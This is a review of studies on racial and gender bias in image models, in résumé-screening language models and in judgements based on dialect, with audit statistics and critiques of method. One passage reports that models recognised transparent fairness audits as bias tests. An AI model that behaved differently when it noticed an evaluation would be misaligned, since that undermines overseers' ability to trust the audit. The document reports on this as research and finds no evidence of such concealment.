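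The errors are more common for some groups than others. People often disagreed about who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who was East Asian or Southeast Asian. The finding of a White majority can hold despite many such errors, especially since it appeared in both audits, which used separate tools. The +206% figure for Middle Eastern people is less reliable.

Random labelling errors would usually shrink the apparent differences between groups, but errors that depend on context could enlarge them. Girrbach and colleagues noticed that their gender classifier sometimes relied on clothing when a person was mostly hidden. If the race classifier treats a headscarf or a desert uniform as a sign of Middle Eastern ethnicity, some of the association between that ethnicity and words such as "terrorist" may come from the classifier.

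### Whether the data predict a model's bias

Researchers who have labels for a whole corpus can test whether a model's associations follow from the data. Girrbach and colleagues completed such a test for gender. For each of more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they found the captions containing the word and calculated what share of the matching pictures showed women. They then measured how strongly CLIP associated the same word with pictures of women rather than men. For Stable Diffusion, they aimed to generate 100 usable pictures per category and counted the women.

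Simple co-occurrence in the training data predicts much of which words a model associates with men or women. A linear fit between the data and the model accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation in gender bias between categories for one CLIP model, depending on the test pictures, and about 64% for two early versions of Stable Diffusion.

The 60–70% figure measures how closely the categories follow a line, not how much of the bias the data cause. The line would fit just as well if a model drew every occupation with 10 percentage points fewer women than the data contain. A good fit therefore can't show whether a model copies its data or exaggerates them.

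The same test for race was inconclusive. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to how rarely the words appeared with people who weren't White. The gender test required a word to appear in at least 100 captions. If each of 100 pictures shows one person and about 7% of people in the dataset are labelled Black, roughly seven of the pictures will show a Black person, but chance alone could easily make that three or eleven. For the smallest groups, the expected number is only one or two. Because the test couldn't measure the link, its result shouldn't count as evidence that models don't inherit racial bias from pictures.

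There is some indirect evidence that image datasets shape the people that image models draw. *BiasIG* (2026), a test of eight image models, found that racial skews depended on the setting and leaned towards discrimination. The paper attributes this pattern to stereotypes and selective reporting in the training data. It argues that a shortage of pictures can't be the only cause, because models would then show too few Black people in every setting. Material like the crime captions in LAION could produce such a pattern, but *BiasIG* tested outputs and didn't trace them back to a corpus.

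### Whether models exaggerate their data

Some early comparisons suggested that image models amplified their training data considerably. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, asked why a model trained to match its data would do that. They studied gender only, comparing Stable Diffusion's pictures of 62 occupations with LAION pictures whose captions named the same occupations. For each occupation, they calculated how much further from an even split the generated pictures were:

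amplification = |generated % women − 50| − |training % women − 50|

In one example, women appeared in 25% of the training pictures of engineers but only 10% of the generated ones, an amplification of 15 percentage points. But many training captions include the phrase "female engineer", while the test prompts used only "an engineer". Among the training pictures whose captions didn't specify gender, 10% of the engineers were women, the same share as in the generated pictures. People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. The captions specified it for 68% of female mechanics and 30% of male ones.

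The apparent amplification shrank as Seshadri and colleagues made the captions and prompts more alike.

| Comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 |

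The figure in the last row is a lower bound, partly because many of those prompts state the gender outright. For captions that don't state it, the figure was 2.05. Most of the original effect therefore came from comparing unlike things, though a little amplification remained.

It's unclear how far this explanation extends to race. If web captions mention race as rarely as COCO's do, removing those mentions would hardly change the comparison. Names and places in captions can still indicate race, and the short prompts leave them out.

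Two experiments on race avoid the problem of mismatched prompts because their models used no captions. Perera and Patel (2023), in *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models*, trained a small diffusion model on faces that were 57% White and 43% Black. Its output was 66% White and 34% Black. The race classifier was 97% accurate on real faces, but it may have been less accurate on generated ones, and the experiment tested only one model on one dataset.

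Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) found in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* that generative adversarial networks, an older type of image model, reproduced the racial mix of their training data to within the margin of error. Truncation, a setting that improves picture quality by keeping the output close to the average face, increased the share of whichever group was more common. In a model trained on a popular face dataset, strong truncation cut the share of Black faces from 4% to zero. When the training set was 80% Black, truncation increased the Black majority.

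Diffusion models have a comparable setting called the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture. At each step, the model predicts the noise with and without the prompt, and the software exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. The effect on a racial mix is roughly:

odds with guidance = odds without a prompt × (odds with the prompt ÷ odds without a prompt)^scale

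Suppose an image model draws White and Black people equally often without a prompt, and the prompt "a doctor" makes the split 60/40, or odds of 1.5. At a guidance scale of 1, the split stays at 60/40. At 2, the odds are 2.25, a split of about 69/31, and at 5 the split is about 88/12. If the split were also 60/40 without a prompt, guidance wouldn't change it. In this simplified arithmetic, guidance exaggerates the difference between what the model draws with the prompt and without it, much as a low temperature makes a language model's most likely words even more likely.

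Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, found that the majority group's share grew with the guidance scale, even in the recent model FLUX.2. They mainly tested gender. They separated the bias a model has at a reference scale from the bias that appears when a user changes the scale, and showed that models adjusted to be fair at one scale can become unfair at another.

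Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, showed that the number of noise-removal steps also affects bias. When they asked Stable Diffusion for portraits of a lawyer, the share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%, generally rising with the number of steps. A score for picture quality levelled off early, while the skew towards men kept growing. In tests on smaller models trained on data with a known bias, the same trained model could reduce or amplify that bias depending on its settings. Roos and colleagues didn't test race, but their results suggest that a measurement of a diffusion model's bias is hard to interpret without the settings used.

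Researchers often can't measure how much newer models amplify bias in their training data because, as Taylor and colleagues point out, developers have become more secretive. The public documentation for Stable Diffusion 3.5 mentions only a wide variety of data, some of it synthetic, so outsiders mostly have to compare current models' pictures with the real workforce. In *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025) found about 30% less variety of skin tone in Stable Diffusion XL's pictures than in those of earlier versions. They also found less variety than in datasets of real faces, but those weren't the pictures the model was trained on.

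## Résumé experiments that change only the applicant's name

Most evidence on racial bias in language models used for hiring comes from paired audits in which a name is the only racial cue. The model scores each version of the application, answers yes or no to each, or ranks several applicants side by side. Audits from 2023 and 2024 found bias in both directions, sometimes in models with the same name. Two experiments from 2026 suggest that the average gap in newer models is small or absent, at least when a short prompt asks for a short answer.

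### Early results

The starkest early result concerns embedding models, which turn a document into a long list of numbers and don't write text. Documents with similar content get similar lists, so an employer's software can search for the résumés whose numbers are closest to those of a job description.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three such models on 554 public résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They gave each résumé a first name and the surname Williams, whose holders are about equally likely to be Black or White. For each job description, they took the closest 10% of résumés and checked whether White and Black names appeared equally often. Across the 27 tests, one for each model and occupation, White-associated names were significantly ahead in 85.1% and Black-associated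 names in 8.6%. When only men's names were compared, White names were ahead in all 27.

It would be easy to read 85.1% as the size of a gap, as if the models had picked White applicants 85% of the time. It is actually the share of tests in which White names had a lead too large to put down to chance, and that lead could be tiny. If a pool contains equal numbers of White and Black names, the test statistic is:

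statistic = (White names picked − Black names picked)² ÷ total picked

A chi-square statistic above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. If a model picks 55 White names and 45 Black ones, the statistic is 10² ÷ 100 = 1, which is not significant. If it picks 50,500 White names and 49,500 Black ones, the statistic is 1,000² ÷ 100,000 = 10, which is significant. The gap has shrunk from ten percentage points to one, but it is now significant because the sample is 1,000 times larger. A model could therefore favour White names in 100% of such tests and still produce shortlists that are only 50.5% White.

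The 27 tests are also not fully independent, because all three models were built from Mistral 7B and one is a further-trained version of another.

A bigger problem is that the White names were more common than the Black ones. Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that appear about 5.5 times as often in a large text corpus, to mirror the ratio of White to Black people in the US population. When they switched to White names as rare as the Black ones, the result reversed, with Black names ahead in 51.9% of the tests and White names in 22.2%. The original White names also included May, Hope and Grant, which probably appear often in large part because they are also ordinary words.

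The preference in the first result can still do harm. If a search tool favours familiar names, applicants with unfamiliar ones lose out, and in the United States many of them will be Black. But the reversal makes it hard to argue that these models prefer White names because of the race those names suggest.

Other audits from the same period found models favouring minority applicants. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) reported that Anthropic's model Claude 2 favoured non-White people in a range of hypothetical decisions. The effect was much smaller when the prompt gave only a name than when it stated the person's race, and for Black-associated names it wasn't statistically significant.

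For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used real applications from 801 people seeking teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They changed the names and pronouns, gave everyone a college from the same short list, and had eight models rate each applicant from 1 to 5. The models generally rated the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions moderately higher than the White ones. The district was unusually diverse, so the researchers reran one model, GPT-3.5, with a mostly White district in West Virginia as the employer, and found the same pattern. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, a later version of the study covered 11 models, and the differences were often just a few percentage points.

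### Fourteen models, one test

These studies are hard to compare because they differ in almost every way, so Gao and colleagues gave fourteen models from eight companies the same test. They took 6,006 American entry-level job postings and wrote four pairs of applicant profiles for each, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. Each model received one profile at a time, with instructions to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

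When both applicants in a pair get the same answer, the pair can't reveal a preference. The result therefore depends on the discordant pairs, in which only one of the two advances. For GPT-3.5-turbo, only the White-named applicant advanced in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The callback gap follows directly:

(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 510 ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

McNemar's test checks whether such a split could be luck. If race had no influence, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss, and the 1,396 tosses should fall about 698 each way. With b and c as the two counts, the statistic is:

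χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = 509² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186

The threshold is again 3.84, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Subtracting 1 slightly corrects for working with whole numbers. The four pairs for each posting aren't fully independent, so Gao and colleagues also repeated the analysis with postings as the unit, and their conclusions about race didn't change.

In the table, a negative gap favours Black-associated names. The last column is the share of pairs in which the two applicants got different answers.

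| Model | Applicants advanced | Callback gap (points) | 95% interval | Only White name advanced | Only Black name advanced | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.82 to +2.43 | 953 | 443 | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 | −0.48 to +0.21 | 871 | 904 | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | −0.16 | −0.40 to +0.07 | 428 | 467 | 3.7% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 | −0.61 to +0.27 | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% |
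| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 | −0.73 to +0.02 | 1,099 | 1,183 | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | −0.37 | −0.73 to −0.01 | 926 | 1,016 | 8.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | −0.40 | −0.75 to −0.07 | 786 | 881 | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | −0.87 to −0.35 | 381 | 527 | 3.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | −0.67 | −0.87 to −0.47 | 193 | 354 | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.94 to −0.44 | 404 | 571 | 4.1% |
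| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −1.42 to −0.66 | 985 | 1,234 | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 49% | −1.04 | −1.32 to −0.73 | 543 | 792 | 5.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −1.91 to −1.29 | 511 | 895 | 5.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | −3.01 | −3.50 to −2.51 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% |

Nine of the thirteen later models significantly favoured Black names. The results for two of the nine, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, are not significant under a stricter threshold that accounts for testing fourteen models. No later model significantly favoured White names.

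GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is about as large in percentage points as the average gap among human employers, but the model advanced 91% of applicants, whereas the employers contacted only about a quarter. The model's gap is therefore only about 2% of its callback rate for Black names, compared with 9% for the employers. But the model rejected roughly 10% of Black-named applicants and 8% of White-named ones, so a Black name raised the risk of rejection by about a quarter. An employer would probably want the model to advance fewer applicants, and the audit can't show what would happen to the gap then.

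GPT-oss-120b had no significant racial gap, yet it gave different answers in 11.7% of pairs (last column). Because it advanced so few people, around 45% of the applicants it did advance were paired with someone it rejected who had the same record. These rejections fell almost equally on both races, which is why the gap is near zero. Rejecting only one of two applicants with the same record is arbitrary whether or not race is the cause, but without pairs that have two White names, or the same name twice, we can't tell how much of the switching is related to race.

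### Whether post-training explains the change

Gao and colleagues suggest that early models learned a preference for White names from their pretraining text, that post-training then reversed this preference in later models, and that developers have since moved towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this account, with their preference for White names going from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14 points.

But the comparison includes only one model from 2023. Size may matter as well as age, since Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names, while the much bigger Llama 3.3 70B, released four months later, had almost none. The earlier audits don't show a simple change over time either. Claude 2, released in 2023, tended to favour minorities, and the GPT-3.5 version that gave minority teachers higher ratings was a January 2024 update of GPT-3.5-turbo.

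A better test compares a post-trained model with its own base version, which has only been pretrained. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) made this comparison for ten openly available models. Each model chose between two applicants, whose names signalled their race, for jobs in 76 occupations. Post-training raised the callback rate for Black names by about 1.5 points on average, but nearly all of that came from Google's Gemma 3 and IBM's Granite 4. Black names were 7.1 and 6.5 points behind in the base versions of these two models, and 0.2 points behind and 1.0 point ahead after post-training.

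Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, compared ten matched pairs of base and post-trained models and stated each candidate's race outright instead of using names. They found that post-training increased the advantage of Black candidates by 413%. The percentage is large because the advantage was nearly zero before post-training. Their estimates imply that a Black candidate's chance of being selected over an otherwise equal candidate rose from about 50.5% to about 52.4%.

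Post-training also increased the weight of qualifications, by 235% to 352%. The base models had hardly responded to qualifications, so their racial effect was small partly because they weren't really doing the task. Much of the change Wang and colleagues measured may come from post-trained models responding more strongly to everything in a résumé, including race.

Post-training can change a racial gap, as the first half of Gao and colleagues' proposal holds, and it removed a large gap in Gemma 3 and Granite 4. However, neither experiment supports the idea that base models generally favour White applicants. Only OpenAI could check what happened between GPT-3.5-turbo and its successors.

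### Hiring, lending and triage

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether audits disagree because their questions are formatted differently. The idea came from *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), which found that models judging requests for charity favoured minority claimants when rating them one at a time but penalised some groups when ranking them together. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, consumer lending and medical triage.

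The experiment used 40,726 requests to five models: Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, which are free to download, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each domain had twelve profiles, and each profile appeared under forty names that signalled a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman. The models rated profiles from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions about whether to shortlist, approve or escalate, and ranked profiles in groups of four, with ties allowed.

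The researchers planned 36 comparisons. In each domain and format, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White ones, and women's names with men's. About two of 36 tests would look significant at the 5% level by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests. None of the 36 differences was significant after that correction, and the reversal didn't appear either.

Black names received higher average ratings than White names on the five-point scale, by 0.047 points in hiring and 0.045 in lending, and both intervals exclude zero before the correction. In triage the difference was only 0.003. Black names may well have a slight real advantage in ratings, in the same direction as most of Gao and colleagues' later models. This advantage doesn't seem to carry over to actual decisions, since the shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by just 0.2 percentage points, which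 is compatible with zero.

A study can also find no gap because it is too small to detect one, so Vohra and Ravikiran ran equivalence tests. In an equivalence test, the researcher first chooses a gap large enough to matter, then checks whether the data rule it out. Vohra and Ravikiran used the gaps from Lukk's charity experiment as their margins, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 places for rankings. If the whole 90% interval around an estimate lies inside the margin, the data rule out a gap that large.

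For hiring ratings, the far end of the interval was 0.084, just inside the margin of 0.090. For hiring rankings, the first sample was too small, and the interval reached 0.174. The researchers then collected 12,000 more ranked places, which brought the far end down to 0.052, inside the margin of 0.067. They disclose that they decided to collect more data after seeing the first estimate. This is not a large weakness, because they fixed the margin before the new data came in.

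The lending and triage rankings are inconclusive. The experiment could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 places in lending and 0.232 in triage, so it could have missed a penalty as large as the one in the charity experiment. To check their method, the researchers planted disparities in the triage rankings. They measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but they couldn't distinguish disparities of 0.10 or less from zero.

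Most of these results, including Gao and colleagues' result for GPT-5.4-mini, come from models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, though employers may well leave it on. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned reasoning on for two models, the hiring advantage for Black names shrank from 0.075 rating points to 0.009. The test was small and exploratory, but it showed no sign that reasoning brings out a hidden preference for White names.

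### List order

Being listed first raised an applicant's rank by an average of 0.11 places (0.094 standard deviations). The largest effect of race or gender was 0.049 standard deviations. Given the uncertainty in these estimates, the true effects could be equal, so it's safer to say that list order mattered about as much as race or gender.

The order of the names can matter far more in weaker models. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) asked small open models which of two first names best fitted a sentence, such as one about a 45th birthday. The odds of choosing the name listed first ranged from about 2.5:1 to 22:1, depending on the model. Race had the weakest influence of anything the study measured. On average the models leaned slightly towards White names, though two of the five leaned the other way. The task wasn't a hiring decision, but such a large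 order effect is a reason for caution when asking a small model to choose between two applicants.

If an audit always listed the White applicant first, an effect of list order would look like racial bias. Researchers avoid this by rotating the order, and Bone and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders. When an employer pastes in applications sorted by surname, list order can still affect the results.

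### Models that recognise the test

A transparent audit shows a model several copies of one application under names associated with different races. When Vohra and Ravikiran did this, all five models they tested ranked the copies equal every time. In a separate session, they showed each model the request it had received and asked what it was for. The models chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list of options 100% of the time, and described a fairness or bias test 89% of the time when answering in their own words.

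The experiment can't show that the models hide a preference when they notice a test. As a control, the researchers also made sets of applications that were identical except for a hobby or a neighbourhood. The models ranked all of those equal too, and their responses described 89% of the sets as bias tests. Identical applications deserve a tie whether or not the model suspects a test, so a transparent ranking audit produces no evidence for or against a racial preference.

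To disguise the audit, Vohra and Ravikiran put different names on applications of varying quality and balanced the names across many groups so that no race got the better applications. When the models described the request in their own words, they called it a bias test only 2% of the time. When they chose from a list that included that answer, they picked it 70% of the time, but they picked it 74% of the time for groups with no racial contrast. The list apparently suggested the answer, so the question measured suggestion more than recognition. Both versions also record only how a model describes a request afterwards, which may differ from what shaped its original answer.

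Gao and colleagues gave their models one applicant at a time. In Vohra and Ravikiran's experiment, no model generated an unprompted comment that a single profile looked like a bias test. It is therefore not very likely that the gaps in the fourteen-model audit were small because the models detected the test, although the two studies mostly used different models.

### Why the studies disagree

Vohra and Ravikiran did not reproduce the reversal between ratings and rankings, but format may still matter, because they allowed ties. A model that must put near-equal applicants in strict order may decide by race or list position. *FAIRE* (Wen, Patil and colleagues, 2025) had five models both score and rank résumés, and the top group differed between the two methods. Among the altered résumés, Llama 3.3 70B gave the Native American versions its highest average score, but it ranked Native American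 applicants last. The study was small, and its rankings compared different people's résumés, so résumé quality may explain part of the difference.

Prompt wording can also affect the results. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Haozhe An and colleagues in which models favoured White over Hispanic applicants in hiring emails, but acceptance rates varied across 820 prompt templates. Vohra and Ravikiran found no effect from two rewordings. One had at first seemed to put Black names 0.32 rating points behind, but their schedule for assigning names had given Black names weaker applications on average. When they compared the same applications, the difference was 0.01.

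Studies also disagree because they signal race in different ways. Stating a person's race affected Claude 2's responses much more than using a name did, and Wilson and Caliskan's result reversed with a different list of White names. A name can also be rare, foreign-sounding or associated with poverty, so two researchers who each choose forty "Black names" may be testing different mixtures of these traits.

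Of the audits in Lukk's comparison that list GPT-3.5 among their models, three found bias against women or minorities, Gaebler and colleagues found the opposite, and one found mixed results. Developers update models without changing their names, so some of these teams may have tested different versions.

The choice of measure can change the direction of a result. Gaebler and colleagues also looked at GPT-3.5's ratings of the 801 real applicants, without swapping any names. If an employer advanced only applicants rated 5, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White ones. With the same ratings but a cut-off of 4, White applicants did better, and with a cut-off of 3 there was hardly any difference. The sample was too small for firm estimates.

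The results probably conflict because most name effects in these models are small enough for design choices to reverse them. Luck can't explain GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for White names in Gao and colleagues' audit, but the same model might not have shown that preference in a different task.

### What a null result certifies

A null result applies only to the model version, prompt and answer format that the researchers tested. It may not hold if an employer uses a newer version, asks for a written assessment instead of one word, or adds details about the company. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by Karvonen and Marks (2025) in which adding realistic context, such as company details, produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates.

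The result is also an average, so a model might favour White names for management jobs and Black names for care work and still show no overall gap. Vohra and Ravikiran used only twelve profiles per domain, which leaves many occupations untested.

The most serious limit is that a name is only one sign of race. Software that deleted the name before the model read the application would pass any audit that changes only the name, because the two copies would become identical. Gaebler and colleagues similarly removed names, pronouns, colleges and other obvious clues from the teaching applications. Selection rates for each racial group barely changed, and a simple statistical model could still predict applicants' race quite accurately from the remaining text.

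## Experiments with dialect and other signs of race

The way people write can suggest their race even when no name appears. Since 2024, researchers have found that language models describe the writer of a message less favourably when it is in African American English than when it is in standard English. Some of the same models describe Black people very favourably when a prompt names their race.

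### The same message in two dialects

Linguists study attitudes to dialect with the matched-guise technique, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and rate the speakers' character. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted the technique for language models as matched-guise probing. One of its messages in African American English begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and the standard English version begins "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". The researchers put each message into a prompt that didn't mention race, such as "a person who says [message] tends to be", and recorded the probability that the model gave to different next words.

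For each word, they then compared the two dialects:

association with AAE = average of log(probability after the AAE message ÷ probability after the standard English message)

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.3% after the AAE message and 0.2% after the other, the ratio is 1.5 and its natural logarithm is about 0.41. A positive average means the model associates the word more strongly with AAE. The measure is relative, so a word can score highly even if the model gives it a low probability after both messages.

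Hofmann and colleagues paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with standard English translations. Writers of the two dialects tend to discuss different things, so the researchers repeated the tests with unrelated tweets, 2,000 in each dialect, and got broadly similar results. They tested twelve versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### Traits, jobs and verdicts

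The models were tested on adjectives from a series of studies, starting in 1933, in which Americans chose the words that best described various ethnic groups. When prompts explicitly mentioned Black people, the five adjectives GPT-4 associated with them most strongly were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For writers of African American English (AAE), they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". In the four models that allowed a full ranking, the adjectives associated with AAE matched human answers from 1933 best and those from 2012 worst.

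Hofmann and colleagues describe these stereotypes as more negative than any that experiments have recorded in humans. The results aren't directly comparable, because people in the earlier studies chose adjectives to describe a group, while the models' adjectives are the ones whose probability rose most when the dialect changed.

The researchers also replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. Psychologist, professor and economist were among the jobs least associated with AAE, while cook, soldier and guard were among the most associated. Across the models, jobs with a stronger link to AAE had lower prestige, and the link accounted for about 19% of the variation in prestige. In GPT-3.5 the link accounted for only 2%, which was not statistically significant, partly because that model linked AAE so strongly with music and entertainment.

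For the criminal judgements, the models had to convict or acquit somebody of an unspecified crime, or sentence a murderer to life in prison or death, with one of the tweets as the only evidence. An earlier version of the paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), breaks down the results by model and includes an additional test of perceived intelligence.

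| Judgement | All models, AAE | All models, standard English | GPT-4, AAE | GPT-4, standard English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convict | 68.7% | 62.1% | 49.8% | 35.3% |
| Sentence to death | 27.7% | 22.8% | 10.5% | 6.2% |
| Low IQ | 67.0% | 60.3% | 94.5% | 83.0% |

A few small models, including the base version of RoBERTa, instead chose the death penalty more often for writers of standard English. The tweets had nothing to do with any crime, so these percentages don't predict what a model would do with a real case file. But they do show that dialect alone can change a model's decision when it has no better information.

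### What human feedback changed

To see whether post-training helps, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which had it. They scored each model's top adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When prompts named race, the average rose from −0.22 to 1.05. For AAE, it moved from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could easily be chance. (The published article prints the first figure without its minus sign, but the reported test statistic fits only the negative value.)

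The researchers conclude that human feedback widens the gap between what models state about Black people and what they associate with African American English. The gap widened only because the statements improved. The two models probably also differ in ways other than human feedback, so the comparison only suggests that feedback caused the change.

They attribute this to developers knowing to look for open racism and removing much of it through filtering and ratings, while few look for prejudice against a dialect. Common datasets for human-feedback training contained no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of AAE and standard English equally. Reward models that score some AAE text lower could increase the prejudice.

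Larger models showed more prejudice against speakers of African American English (AAE) but less when prompts explicitly mentioned Black people. But the largest size class in that comparison contained only GPT-3.5, so the effect of size is hard to separate from the effect of OpenAI's training.

### Ratings side by side

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same 2,019 tweet pairs. The models were DeepSeek-V3, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and an OpenAI model that the paper calls GPT-4.0-mini. All three appear to date from 2024, so they are well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

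The models rated the content of each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, arranged as six pairs of opposites such as politeness and rudeness. In one condition the model saw a single tweet, and in the other it saw both versions together. The researchers measured the gap with Cohen's d:

d = average difference between the two ratings ÷ standard deviation of the differences

If the standard English tweets score half a point higher on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of one point, d is 0.5, which researchers usually call a medium effect. When the models rated tweets one at a time, they rated standard English more favorably on nearly every trait, mostly by small to medium amounts. The effect was between 0.59 and 0.69 for articulation in all three models, and below 0.2 for determination.

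Showing the models both versions together widened most of the gaps. DeepSeek-V3's average effect grew by 52%. The table gives average ratings in the side-by-side condition, with standard English first and AAE second.

| Trait | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4.0-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articulation | 3.31 / 1.83 | 3.51 / 2.87 | 3.84 / 3.03 |
| Intelligence | 2.89 / 2.30 | 3.13 / 2.82 | 3.01 / 2.61 |
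| Laziness | 2.12 / 3.02 | 1.76 / 2.14 | 1.43 / 1.72 |
| Rudeness | 2.06 / 2.64 | 1.87 / 2.24 | 2.37 / 3.15 |
| Determination | 3.03 / 3.00 | 3.48 / 3.20 | 3.01 / 2.79 |

This matters for hiring because a recruiter who wants a shortlist will often ask for a comparison. But comparison may not be the only cause of the increase. The single-tweet prompt is only about the tweet's content, while the side-by-side prompt requests scores for "Person 1" and "Person 2", which encourages the model to judge the writers. Llama also refused about 40% of the single-tweet requests but only 11% of the paired ones, so its two sets of ratings cover different tweets. Other versions of Llama didn't consistently show the increase.

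### Why labels helped in one study and hurt in another

Kondapally and colleagues also ran both conditions with a label stating each tweet's dialect. When the tweets were shown side by side, the labels made the gaps even larger in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini. The researchers present this as contrary to the finding by Hofmann and colleagues that models' responses were far more favorable when race was explicit.

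The two studies use "explicit" in different senses, which probably explains most of the conflict. Hofmann and colleagues used the words "Black" and "White" in prompts that contained no tweet. Kondapally and colleagues added a label to a tweet already written in AAE, so the model received both the dialect and the label. Their label also names a dialect, not a group of people. Developers have trained models hard not to insult Black people, but that training may not cover rating the sophistication of a text labelled AAVE (another name for AAE).

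The test format also matters. When tweets were presented one at a time, which is closer to Hofmann and colleagues' method, labels reduced the gaps in DeepSeek-V3 and Llama. Only the side-by-side results clearly show labels widening the gaps, and the published prompt for that format puts the standard English tweet first. Unless the researchers rotated the order, list position may account for some of the difference. An experiment that put the word "Black" beside an AAE tweet, in both formats, would help settle the question.

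### Names, dialect and labels give different verdicts

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared several racial cues in the same experiment, using Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In its 14.8 million prompts, imaginary users asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether someone had broken the law. The right answer never depended on the user's race.

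The researchers signalled race in four ways. They gave the model a stored note with the user's first name, a note stating the user's race, or an earlier conversation by a real Black or White user. For dialect, they had another model translate the question into African American English (AAE) and a native speaker check the results. For example, "I have had unexplained weight loss" became "I done had unexplained weight loss".

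When names signalled race, Black and White users usually got nearly the same answers on average. Dialect and stated race often changed the answers, but not always in the same direction. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues made a favourable answer to the same question more likely for Black users, and others made it less likely.

For each of the nine combinations of model and topic, Tonneau and colleagues identified the direction in which most cues pointed. Individual cues for race pointed the other way in 32.4% of cases, and dialect did so in six of the nine combinations.

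The majority isn't necessarily right, though, and some of these disagreements involve gaps too small to matter. Even so, in eight of the nine combinations, at least two cues gave opposite results whose 95% intervals didn't overlap. An auditor who had picked only one of those cues could have reported a clear bias in either direction.

This is partly because some cues signal race to the model much more strongly than others. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it answered "Black" for 99.3% of the prompts that stated the user was Black, but for 9.7% of those written in African American English. For prompts with Black-associated names, the figure ranged from 8.6% to 35.6%, depending on the list of names.

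OLMo 2 never guessed "Black" from AAE, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models. A model seems able to treat AAE speakers differently without classifying them as Black in any way that a direct question reveals. A developer who checked only whether a model could guess a user's race would miss this difference in treatment.

### Stating a race and sounding like one

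In a smaller experiment, Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B to finish sentence fragments from Wikipedia. Some prompts included a profile, such as a Black male sales executive. Others had no profile but gave the instruction in African American English (AAE) or Singaporean English.

Qwen always answered, but Gemma failed to complete the sentence 7.5 percentage points more often for a stated Black user than for a stated White one. This gap nearly disappeared when dialect, rather than a stated profile, signaled the user's race. Only 38 of the 1,743 failures were refusals on policy grounds. In most of the others, the model did something like asking for the full prompt.

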